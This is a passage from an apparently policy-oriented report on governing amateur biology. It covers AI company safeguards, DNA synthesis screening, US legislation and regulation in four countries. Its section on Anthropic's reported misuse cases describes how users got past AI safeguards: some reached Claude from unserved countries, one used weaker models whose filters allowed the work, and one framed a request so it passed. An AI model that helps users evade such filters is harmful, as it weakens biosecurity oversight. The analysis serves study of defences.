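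The more basic objection is that a pledge does not bind people who have not signed it, or even the signatories' employers. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) states that several of the company's senior people signed as individuals. GeekWire reported that researchers from Google DeepMind, which made the protein-structure model AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, although the company said it had its own safety commitments. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025.

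Missing signatures matter more here than in a fishery, because a single exception can defeat the norm. Most of the fish survive if 19 boats out of 20 respect a catch limit, but if one research group out of 20 publishes a dangerous tool, everybody has it. As an invented example, if each of 20 groups is 95 per cent likely to withhold the tool, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is only about 36 per cent.

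The pledge could still influence people who never sign it. Among other things, it suggests making DNA screening a condition of publication. Journals could then refuse papers from researchers who used a supplier that doesn't screen orders, much as the NIH could refuse grants to researchers who ignored its guidelines. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a set of recommendations from a January 2025 meeting, builds on the commitments and is aimed partly at research funders. Such conditions would reach most academics and many companies, but not an amateur who has no grant and does not plan to publish.

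| Case | Membership | Monitoring | Sanctions | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Trade association's members | Self-assessment | Gentle pressure, no expulsions | None for the codes |
| US amateur radio | Licensed operators | Trained volunteers and the FCC | From an advisory notice to prison | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Informal, few laboratories | Colleagues | Disapproval | None |
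| Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | NIH-funded institutions | Biosafety committees | Loss of grants | Funding conditions |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Informal | A few confidants | Private criticism, later prison | Vague until 2021 |
| Responsible AI x Biodesign | People who sign | No public checks | None specified | None |
| DIY biology codes | Informal | Fellow members, where they share a lab | Criticism or exclusion from a lab | None |

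## What do formal controls add, and what do they miss?

Formal controls can reach people who never meet another amateur. An AI company can refuse a request or close an account, and a DNA maker can decline an order, even if no one near the customer has noticed a problem. But companies know little about their customers. The most detailed public account of possible biological misuse of an AI model concerns professional scientists, and the company could not tell whether they meant harm even after investigating them. There is also no US law requiring AI companies to run these controls, and the new federal rules on buying synthetic DNA bind only researchers who take federal money.

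### How an AI company polices its users

The first safeguard is usually an automated filter, or classifier. Investigators can then review everything an account has done over several weeks and check whether other accounts seem to belong to the same people. If they find a breach of the rules, the company can ban the user. Under trusted access, the company instead withholds a sensitive capability by default and gives it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

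Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how these safeguards performed in five cases where people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform. It did not name the countries or institutions because the users were working scientists, whom it did not accuse of intending harm.

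The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. This discrepancy led Anthropic to investigate, even though the filter had already blocked the request. The investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, which a filter judging one request at a time could not have discovered.

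Anthropic found the second case the same month. A researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

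The other three projects went ahead with little interference. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could be used to strengthen one. Another researcher compiled an atlas of venom toxins and built software to optimise them, hoping to find painkillers and antidepressants. The fifth researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identities of some toxins vague in progress reports.

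Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, opened by saying that the company had blocked five concerning chats, but only the first case fits that description. The filter had not malfunctioned in the others. Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were experts, and the toxin researchers were designing new compounds. The five cases are therefore a poor test of how well the filter works against novices.

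Anthropic banned the accounts, and in the chikungunya case it also shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Some users later regained access.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for being in countries it does not serve, so it never had to decide whether their science was dangerous enough to justify a ban. A DIY biologist in Ohio or Manchester breaks no such rule by logging in. To ban that person, the company would have to judge the biology, which is harder.

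### Why intent remained unclear

Everything the five scientists did had a plausible peaceful purpose. Research on how a virus spreads can help public health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, and toxins have yielded useful drugs. Anthropic argues that users who openly state bad intent are mostly unsophisticated, because a capable user can make every request look legitimate. Scientists may not even know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If someone in that position used a chatbot today, they would honestly describe a peaceful project.

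Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He said all the pathogens were already public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Work at a military institute does not prove a connection either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications and funding, the institution's affiliations, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. An AI company can look up some of this, but finding evidence of an active weapons programme is a matter for intelligence agencies.

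The scientists' efforts to use Claude from countries where it is unavailable are also ambiguous. Koblentz said they could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or a wish to use the best tools for one's research and career. Anthropic's figures give the innocent explanation some support. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so many scientists with little to hide were evidently also getting around the restrictions. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain by ambition, though state-funded researchers can have legitimate reasons for confidentiality.

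Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent. They also don't establish how much misuse its safeguards catch, because Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had found and nobody knows how many it missed. Community labs' clean record likewise doesn't rule out undetected misuse, though Anthropic, unlike the labs, has published some detections.

Self-policing among amateurs would have made no difference to any of the five. They belonged to institutions, and nothing suggests they dealt with community labs. Professional self-policing might not have helped much either. Colleagues could see the work, but in at least two cases the state was supporting it, so a worried colleague who reported it to the authorities would have been complaining to the sponsor. An AI company in another country had no stake in the project and could act without local support.

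Tom Inglesby, director of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, praised Anthropic for finding and disclosing the five cases, but said "the bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." He added that no US policy requires companies to assess their frontier or biological models for such risks. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter or release the report. A competitor may do neither, and SecureBio's tests had already shown that models differ widely in what they refuse. None of these safeguards restricts a person who runs an open-weight model privately.

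Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review powerful models before their public release, in place of today's voluntary consultations between companies and federal officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could conduct the reviews. They might set a minimum standard for filters, but they would not make a scientist's intentions easier to judge.

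### Whom should a company trust?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that filters cannot allow beneficial uses of advanced biology while preventing harmful ones, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. Anthropic now believes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. A company would decide whom to trust using signals from the user's account and institution, and would keep enough data to spot misuse afterwards.

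This is a sensible response to anonymous users, but its main difficulty is that it would not have excluded the people in the five cases. They were real scientists, several of them at credible institutions, so they would have passed a check on whether an applicant is a genuine researcher. Keeping them out would have required a judgement about their governments, which is as much a political decision as a scientific one.

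A DIY biologist, such as a retired biochemist with a garage lab, may have a harmless project and decades of experience but no employer to confirm either. If AI companies rely on institutional credentials, they will shut out many amateurs who pose no threat while admitting professionals they know little more about. A community lab could in principle vouch for its members, since its managers know what people are working on, but AI companies would then have to decide which labs to believe.

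### What DNA makers check

A person with good advice from an AI model still needs biological material. Many experiments use synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order and ship within days. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies check what customers have ordered and who they are.

Nucleic acid screening began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations started work on safeguards after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and developed screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s. In 2009 a group of manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to set common standards.

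In the customer check, a company asks whether the buyer is real, belongs to a recognised organisation and has a good reason to want the sequence. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, told the online magazine Big Think that an expert on fungi who suddenly ordered viral sequences would merit a longer conversation. The check may be awkward for amateurs, because some makers may refuse to ship to a home address or deal with customers who use personal email accounts. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US federal preparedness agency ASPR, extends the check beyond the first buyer. It recommends verifying each recipient of a sequence of concern, meaning one associated with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and keeping records when the sequence is transferred.

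For the sequence check, software compares the order with known pathogens and toxins. Many consortium members sort the results into green, yellow and red. Green sequences raise no concern, yellow ones may come from a pathogen without being risky themselves, and red ones need serious attention. When there is a close match, the company's staff review what they know about the customer and decide whether the order makes sense, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to place it.

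In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, reported that about 5 per cent of orders to consortium members needed this extra attention. Screening a green sequence cost the maker $1.25, a yellow one $209 and a red one $598. If each order contained one sequence, screening would have cost an average of between about $12 per order (if every flagged order were yellow) and $31 (if every one were red). Flagged orders would account for about 90 per cent or more of the total cost.

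So most of the cost of screening comes from people investigating doubtful orders, nearly all of which are presumably innocent. A maker can save money by improving its software to flag fewer harmless orders, but it can save more by not screening at all. The figures are more than a decade old, and automation has probably reduced the costs since, but makers still have a financial incentive not to screen.

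Nobody knows how many DNA companies screen their orders. As of December 2025, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science had identified 69 that do and 16 that do not, but it did not know whether more than 600 others did. Only about one company in ten is therefore known to screen. The proportion of orders screened is probably much higher, because many of the largest makers screen. Among the 85 companies whose practice is known, 81 per cent screen, but this probably overstates the rate across all companies, since those that screen have good reason to advertise it.

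Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). They also want 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Past tests have found gaps in screening software, and its developers patched the gaps they identified.

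Monrad and colleagues also want published information to stay vague enough that a person with bad intentions can't easily work out which companies are lax. That is prudent, but it makes public accountability harder, because an honest customer, or a community lab choosing a supplier, may not be able to find out either. Official certification can help, because a government can publish a list of approved suppliers without describing how the rest fall short.

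### From voluntary practice to federal policy

In April 2024, the US government first made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the requirement, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. Researchers with this funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Companies attested to their own compliance, without independent verification.

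In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and for most of that year researchers had an official page promising an update. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes the changes. Federally funded researchers must now buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

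Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their staff. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. But Endy doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but warns that it will greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

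The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out most DIY biologists, who usually pay for their own materials. It may still affect them, because a supplier that wants to keep its university customers has to be certified and may find it simpler to screen everybody than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes this will happen, but NTI points out that nothing requires it and that a company with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

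### The bills in Congress

A law could remove this limit by placing the duty on whoever sells the DNA. The government cannot use grant conditions to control amateurs who have no grants, but those amateurs still have to buy DNA from someone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on checking orders and customers. It would also set up audits, including unannounced tests of companies' screening. A court could order an individual who broke the rules to pay up to $500,000, and a company up to $750,000.

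The bill also tries to limit the burden on legitimate customers. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get faster reviews, and companies would not have to check who was buying clearly harmless sequences. The exemption matters more to amateurs than the faster reviews do, because they have no accredited university to rely on. Nearly all the DIY biologists in the 2013 survey used organisms that do not cause disease, so if regulators wrote the exemption broadly, many of them could keep ordering with little extra trouble.

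In June 2026 an unusually broad group signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a co-organiser. The letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), concedes that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. It also asks for records of every order, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check, and claims that knowing orders can be traced would deter misuse.

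The deterrence argument is plausible for people who expect investigators to find them, but weaker for anyone who doesn't care about being caught. The signatories also have an interest in the proposal. Mandatory screening would place the burden on an industry other than the AI executives' own, and DNA companies that already screen would no longer compete with cheaper rivals that don't. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they make the companies' agreement weaker evidence for it than it looks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the challenges for screening policy.

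Congress has not acted on the letter. A companion bill in the House, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge it with the Senate bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026, and both will lapse if this Congress ends in January without passing them.

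The House did pass a gentler bill, H.R. 3029, in July (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The committee's summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, says the bill would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards. Good standards would help companies that want to screen well but would not reach those that would rather not screen, which was the weakness of Responsible Care in the chemical industry.

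Other countries are no further ahead. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and has said it will make screening compulsory if necessary, while the European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening safeguards. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell in the United States. Sellers with no American customers would not face that requirement.

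### How the controls compare with community norms

| | AI company safeguards | DNA synthesis screening | Community norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Users of that company's service | Customers of companies that screen | People who share a lab or forum |
| Knowledge of context | Detailed questions, little about the person | The sequence, the customer and a stated purpose | Personal acquaintance and sight of the work |
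| False alarms | Refusals of harmless questions | About 5% of orders needed review in 2015 | No published count |
| Privacy | Staff may read stored conversations | Suppliers keep order records for years | Colleagues watch, and may call the police |
| Cost to legitimate research | Missing or weaker answers | Staff time, delay and paperwork | Volunteers' time and some mistrust |
| Power to compel | Refusal and bans, at the company's choice | Refusal, with legal force only for federally funded buyers | Exclusion from a lab |

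Formal controls cover far more people than community norms do, but each applies at only one stage. Screening synthetic DNA would probably have done nothing about the warehouse in Reedley, where the worry was vials of existing pathogens. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. With community norms, a person at the next bench may notice trouble at any stage, including some that involve neither a chatbot nor a DNA order.

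The difference in context is largest when a project is ambiguous. Anthropic had thousands of messages from the bird flu researcher and still could not tell what the work was ultimately for. A colleague in the same laboratory might have known. With an amateur, the gap could be wider, because there may be no publications or institution for a company to look up, while members of a community lab may have known the person for years. But familiarity can also lead people to keep concerns private. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plan to edit embryos treated it as a matter between colleagues. A DNA company has less reason to worry about a customer's feelings, but it has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

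Some false alarms do more damage than others. If a filter wrongly refuses a question, the user is annoyed and can ask elsewhere. A wrongly flagged DNA order costs the supplier a few hundred dollars and takes up some of the customer's time. A mistaken report to the FBI can do more lasting harm, both to the person named and to the community lab. Companies can therefore act on weaker suspicion than neighbours can, but they should not set the threshold too low, since refusals also drive honest users towards models with fewer safeguards.

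Privacy is a more serious objection to the AI companies than their critics in DIY biology seem to realize. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude, and that providers will gain a view of potential threats that even governments lack. It sees this as an opportunity for early warning, and it may well be right, but the same records also contain unpublished ideas, grant applications and many innocent questions. Scroggins was uneasy about FBI agents collecting information through friendly chats with biohackers. An AI company can learn more from a month of someone's questions, and the user may never find out that anyone has read them. DNA orders reveal less, and the Senate bill would exempt customers' information from public records requests.

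Both kinds of company can refuse a request, but they need the authorities to do anything more, such as enter a garage or seize a sample. Under the November policy, verified screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. American community labs are also supposed to take their concerns to the FBI, so a flagged order and a lab's concern about the same person could reach the same agency. AI companies have no comparable duty to report and still decide for themselves what to pass on and to whom.

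## Would regulating amateur labs strengthen their norms or weaken them?

Regulation could strengthen amateur labs' norms or weaken them. Rules that make shared labs the easiest place to work bring amateurs together where others can see them, but rules that make those labs too expensive to run may lead amateurs to work at home. The legal duty that people have blamed for the decline of British DIY biology after about 2016 was already more than 20 years old by then. No country appears to have measured whether its rules make lab members more likely to report misuse.

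### Rules in four countries

In the United States, people who pay for their own work can put a gene into harmless bacteria at home without telling the federal government. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power than many biohackers realise, according to *Regulating genetic biohacking*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow. A home gene-editing kit can legally count as a drug, and the agency's authority may apply even when people give materials away. As of 2019, the FDA had taken no public enforcement action against biohackers for genome editing.

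Since January 2020, a narrow California law has required anyone selling a gene-therapy kit in the state to warn buyers, online and on the package, that the kit is not for self-administration. Community labs can point to the warning when a member wants to inject themselves, but the law does not require sellers to check or report their customers.

Britain regulates genetic modification by hobbyists as well as companies, because *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* extend the legal meaning of "work" to any contained use of such organisms. Contained use means use behind barriers that protect people and the environment. Before starting, the person responsible must assess the risks, take expert advice, notify the authorities about the premises and wait for an acknowledgement, which is due within 10 working days.

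That is enough to begin work in the lowest of the four risk classes. A first class 2 project normally requires a 45-day wait and advice from a safety committee, and classes 3 and 4 require written consent. Nothing in the notification rule limits it to institutions, though one British organiser told Eireiner that the rules made a home lab for genetic work impossible.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees this work, has little contact with amateurs. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) describes the HSE as talking to community labs only occasionally and gathering intelligence on them covertly. Most of the British DIY biologists interviewed for the paper had never heard from a regulator.

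Germany's rules are stricter. Its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 allows genetic modification only in facilities that the authorities have approved or registered, and Eireiner found that most community labs avoid it altogether. The German states enforce the law, which leaves amateurs unsure whom to contact. One asked Eireiner for the name of anyone at a ministry who dealt with biosecurity.

Canada requires a licence for work with most organisms that cause human disease, but not for the harmless ones that most amateurs use. Community labs must meet the same requirements as academic and industrial labs. The Public Health Agency of Canada treats DIY biology as safe until proven otherwise and has focused on getting to know the people who do it. The agency hosted national summits for them in 2016 and 2020, and had added no new rules by early 2023.

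| | Modifying harmless organisms | Contact with authorities | State of the amateur scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal rule for self-funded work | FBI coordinators; little from the FDA as of 2019 | Largest and oldest |
| Britain | Notify the premises first | Occasional | Shrinking since about 2016–17 |
| Germany | Only in approved or registered facilities | Little, with no clear contact | Growing, mostly without genetic modification |
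| Canada | No pathogen licence needed | Summits and regular contact | Mixed, with some closures |

### Did regulation cause the British decline?

*DIY biology a risk in the making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Britain the most revealing case of how small regulatory changes affect amateurs. It points out that the decline there coincided with Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notification requirements, which it dates from 2014. The post cites Eireiner for the decline, but Eireiner does not attribute it to those requirements.

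None of the British organisers Eireiner interviewed could say for certain why there were so few labs. Many suspected high rents, a shortage of suitable buildings and a lack of funding, while others thought the craze had passed. MadLab in Manchester closed its biology lab because its organisers found other opportunities. Labs lost members when COVID-19 arrived, which left them with less income from fees and fewer volunteers.

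The dates do not support the regulatory explanation either. Britain already had similar rules in 1992. The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992* (vLex) ban genetic modification outside contained use and cover people who are neither employers nor employees. *The Health and Safety (Fees) Regulations 1999* list a £150 charge for notifying premises under those rules. London Biohackspace, thought to be Britain's first community lab, opened in 2011, so the British movement developed entirely under a duty to notify.

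HSE's *What's new about the 2014 regulations?* explains that the regulations consolidated the rules of 2000 and three sets of amendments, with some changes to make them more proportionate to risk. Most people who had already notified their work did not have to do so again. The amateur scene reached its peak two or three years later.

The fee did not change much either. *Fees for notifications and applications under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000* lists it as £465 in 2007, and *Fees for notifications and applications under the 2014 GMO Regulations* lists it as £491 in 2016. HSE's *Do I need to pay a fee?* lists £538 for the lowest class. The fee has therefore risen 16 per cent since 2007, far less than prices generally.

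Even if the dates had matched, timing alone would not have shown cause, because rents, fashions and volunteers' lives were also changing. The same caution applies to the pandemic, which came too late to have started a decline in 2017 but could well have deepened it. Even the date of the peak comes from practitioners' recollections rather than a yearly count of labs or members.

Comparing countries doesn't support the idea that regulation causes amateur labs to decline. Germany's scene kept growing under stricter rules, while in Canada, where the rules are lighter, Montreal's community lab closed its premises in 2022 and Toronto's group went quiet. The comparison shows that the movement can grow under strict rules, but it can't prove that regulation is harmless, because it covers only three countries, with different rents, universities and sources of money.

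A better test would compare British groups that modify organisms with those that do not. If the notification rules caused closures, the groups that modify organisms should have closed faster. In 2022 the Cambridge and London labs were the only community labs with the necessary notifications, and both were still open. That is weak evidence against the claim, since well-organised labs may be more likely both to notify and to stay open.

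Regulation may still have made recovery harder. The same paperwork is a bigger burden for three volunteers than for ten. One organiser told Eireiner that no British policy had been a barrier to their lab, yet described the barriers to genetic work as "very, very, very high". Both statements can be true if an established lab can manage the requirements and a newcomer cannot. Anyone the rules had put off entirely was also unlikely to be among the seven British people interviewed.

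### Do rules push work out of sight?

According to the displacement argument, some amateurs who face a costly rule will carry on at home, where other members cannot see them. The best support comes from a German organiser, who told Eireiner that much activity happens at home and that anyone who tries to open a shared space quickly faces "thousands of regulatory requirements" that are too expensive to satisfy. German groups often meet in basements, gardens and co-working spaces instead.

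Most of that work does not worry biosecurity specialists. German amateurs grow mushrooms, study sustainable farming and develop materials, and nearly all those interviewed were content with the limits on genetic modification. The rules may have shaped their interests, or people who wanted to modify organisms may have gone elsewhere. The interviews cannot show which happened, but the difference matters because only in the second case would there be frustrated amateurs whom nobody is watching.

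Some rules draw people into community labs. British members told Eireiner that their lab could supply materials that biosafety and biosecurity regulation would normally prevent them from ordering to a home address. This restriction therefore gave them a reason to work alongside other people.

Whether a rule helps depends on how many people leave shared labs and how much better the remaining members become at reporting misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 amateurs work in shared labs and that members there would report half of any misuse around them. If misuse were spread evenly among amateurs, members would report 40 per cent of it. If a new rule led five members to give up the hobby and five others to work at home, 70 of the remaining 95 amateurs would be in shared labs. Members would then have to report 54 per cent of the misuse around them to keep the overall share at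 40 per cent.

So a modest improvement in reporting could make up for modest displacement. But misuse would not be spread evenly, and if the few people with something to hide leave first, better reporting in the labs they left will not catch them.

### What a legal duty adds to a norm

A law can settle arguments that a voluntary code cannot. When Kuiken criticised Josiah Zayner's kits for breaching the 2011 code, another DIY biologist could reply that the code no longer represented everybody. A member of a British lab who finds a colleague modifying bacteria in premises that nobody has notified to the regulator can point to a legal duty that applies whether or not the colleague agrees with it. The member can also raise the matter without accusing anyone of bad intentions.

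Legal authority would also help the people who advise amateurs. When the JOGL platform set up its Biosafety Advisory Board, some participants wanted the board to approve or reject projects, but most of its members preferred only to advise. Some members doubted that they had any legitimate authority over other people's work, and one worried about liability if an approved project hurt somebody. A statute could give such a board defined powers and protect members who used them in good faith.

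The second benefit is a place to report concerns, but a law does not create one automatically. Germany has the strictest rules of the four countries and some of the amateurs most willing to cooperate. Several wanted clearer standards and closer contact with policymakers, and had thought at length about how someone might misuse a lab and how to prevent it, but they didn't know whom to call. Amateurs in the United States have fewer legal duties, yet they can call an FBI coordinator.

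Protection for people who report is the least developed of the three benefits. Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers from losing their jobs, whereas a hobbyist who reports risks losing friends or lab access, or being sued for defamation. The British regulations treat amateur genetic modification as work for safety purposes, but that does not give a club member an employee's protection against retaliation. Duties without such protection could even make members less candid if they feared that admitting a spill would close their lab.

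Regulation can also draw the line in the wrong place. The British rules classify projects by their risk to health and the environment, not by the intentions of the people doing them. Someone with bad intentions could notify regulators of a harmless first project, as required, and so make their lab look legitimate. The rules also cover only modified organisms, so other laws have to deal with someone who keeps a natural pathogen.

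### Regulation through engagement

Zettler and colleagues propose a middle course for the United States. They argue that the FDA already has enough power and should use it mainly to educate, warn and set standards. The agency could explain its jurisdiction in plain language, publish guidance on typical experiments, name staff whom biohackers can contact, and ask biohackers how it should use its authority. They model this approach on the FBI's outreach to community labs.

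Zettler and colleagues take a warning from the stem cell industry. Clinics selling unproven treatments spread across the United States during years when the limits of the FDA's authority were unclear and the agency had little contact with them. Zettler and colleagues want regulators to reach biohackers earlier, while their norms are still forming and before secrecy and risk-taking become normal.

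They also accept that some people will break any rule. Seeking perfect compliance would use up scarce enforcement staff, slow useful work and provoke a political backlash, so they reject bans such as the one a consumer group in Australia had demanded. This position is sensible for self-experimentation but less so for biosecurity, where one person breaking the rules could harm many others. The article is mostly about self-experimentation and predates AI models that can help with laboratory work.

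Zettler and colleagues do not expect private norms to fill gaps in regulation, partly because many places have no community lab. Patent holders could attach safety conditions to licences for gene-editing tools, and someone hurt by a kit could probably sue its seller. Both methods pressure companies that have money to lose, but a lawsuit can only follow an injury.

Canada comes closest to a trial of engagement between a regulator and amateur labs. Of the three groups Eireiner interviewed, Canadian DIY biologists were the most positive about their regulator, and several said the summits had helped them meet one another. But one praised the agency because it had not added rules. Goodwill towards a regulator that asks for little is poor evidence that members would report a friend to it, and nobody has published figures on whether they do.

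### Designs that combine law and community

Four measures could each strengthen some of the five premises of self-policing, which run from contact with the community to a timely response.

| Measure | What it would strengthen | Whom it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of shared labs | A timely response, because authorities and labs know each other | People who work only at home |
| Access to a biosafety committee | Recognition of dangerous work | People who lie about a project or never submit it |
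| Protected reporting | Willingness to report, and a response if the recipient must act | People whose work nobody sees |
| Supplier checks that recognise community labs | Contact with the community, and sight of what members order | People who buy through their own company or already have what they need |

Registration could follow the British system for low-risk work, in which a lab submits its details and waits only for an acknowledgement. The law would have to define a shared lab, because a rule that covered any two friends sharing a bench would be hard to enforce. In Eireiner's 2021 survey, 10 per cent of respondents used a shared home space such as a garage.

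A register also goes out of date. British practitioners complain of "zombie spaces", labs that look active online but leave messages from newcomers and regulators unanswered. The 2014 regulations require people to tell the authorities when they stop using notified premises, but a lab whose volunteers have left may have nobody to do it. Requiring labs to confirm each year that they are still operating would identify the inactive ones, but it would add another form to fill in.

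Grants could encourage amateur labs to register. Organisers in all three countries Eireiner studied wanted access to grants, and German groups have kept projects going on awards of a few hundred to a few thousand euros. A government could offer registered labs similar sums for safety training, which it already wants them to have.

Universities and companies already have biosafety committees. Opening them to nearby community labs would let lab members ask about a design they do not understand, including one from an AI model. Britain already requires expert advice on genetic modification, and for the lowest risk class one qualified person is enough. A small lab could meet that standard if its adviser were insured and paid for some of their time.

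Protected reporting would need a recipient whom amateurs do not fear. HSE's specialist inspectors both advise and inspect centres working with modified organisms. Inspecting gives them knowledge of laboratories that helps them advise, but an organiser may hesitate to ask a question of someone who could later find fault with the lab. A separate advice line could take questions and admissions of accidents in confidence, and pass on only signs of deliberate harm or immediate danger.

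Supplier recognition of registered labs would help people who work alone the most, because it would give honest amateurs an easier legal way to order DNA. Zettler and colleagues report that some biohackers have found ways around DNA makers' limits on home deliveries. If suppliers accepted orders through a registered lab, a manager who knew the buyer would see what was arriving. The manager would have to review each order, because otherwise a member could use the lab's good reputation to avoid scrutiny.

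All of this assumes that a lab has enough trainers for the people it attracts. British organisers already struggle to find qualified volunteers to train newcomers, and one described laboratory teaching as close to an apprenticeship. If a supplier rule sent 50 home biologists to a lab with two trainers, their orders would be visible, but the trainers would have little time to get to know each person.
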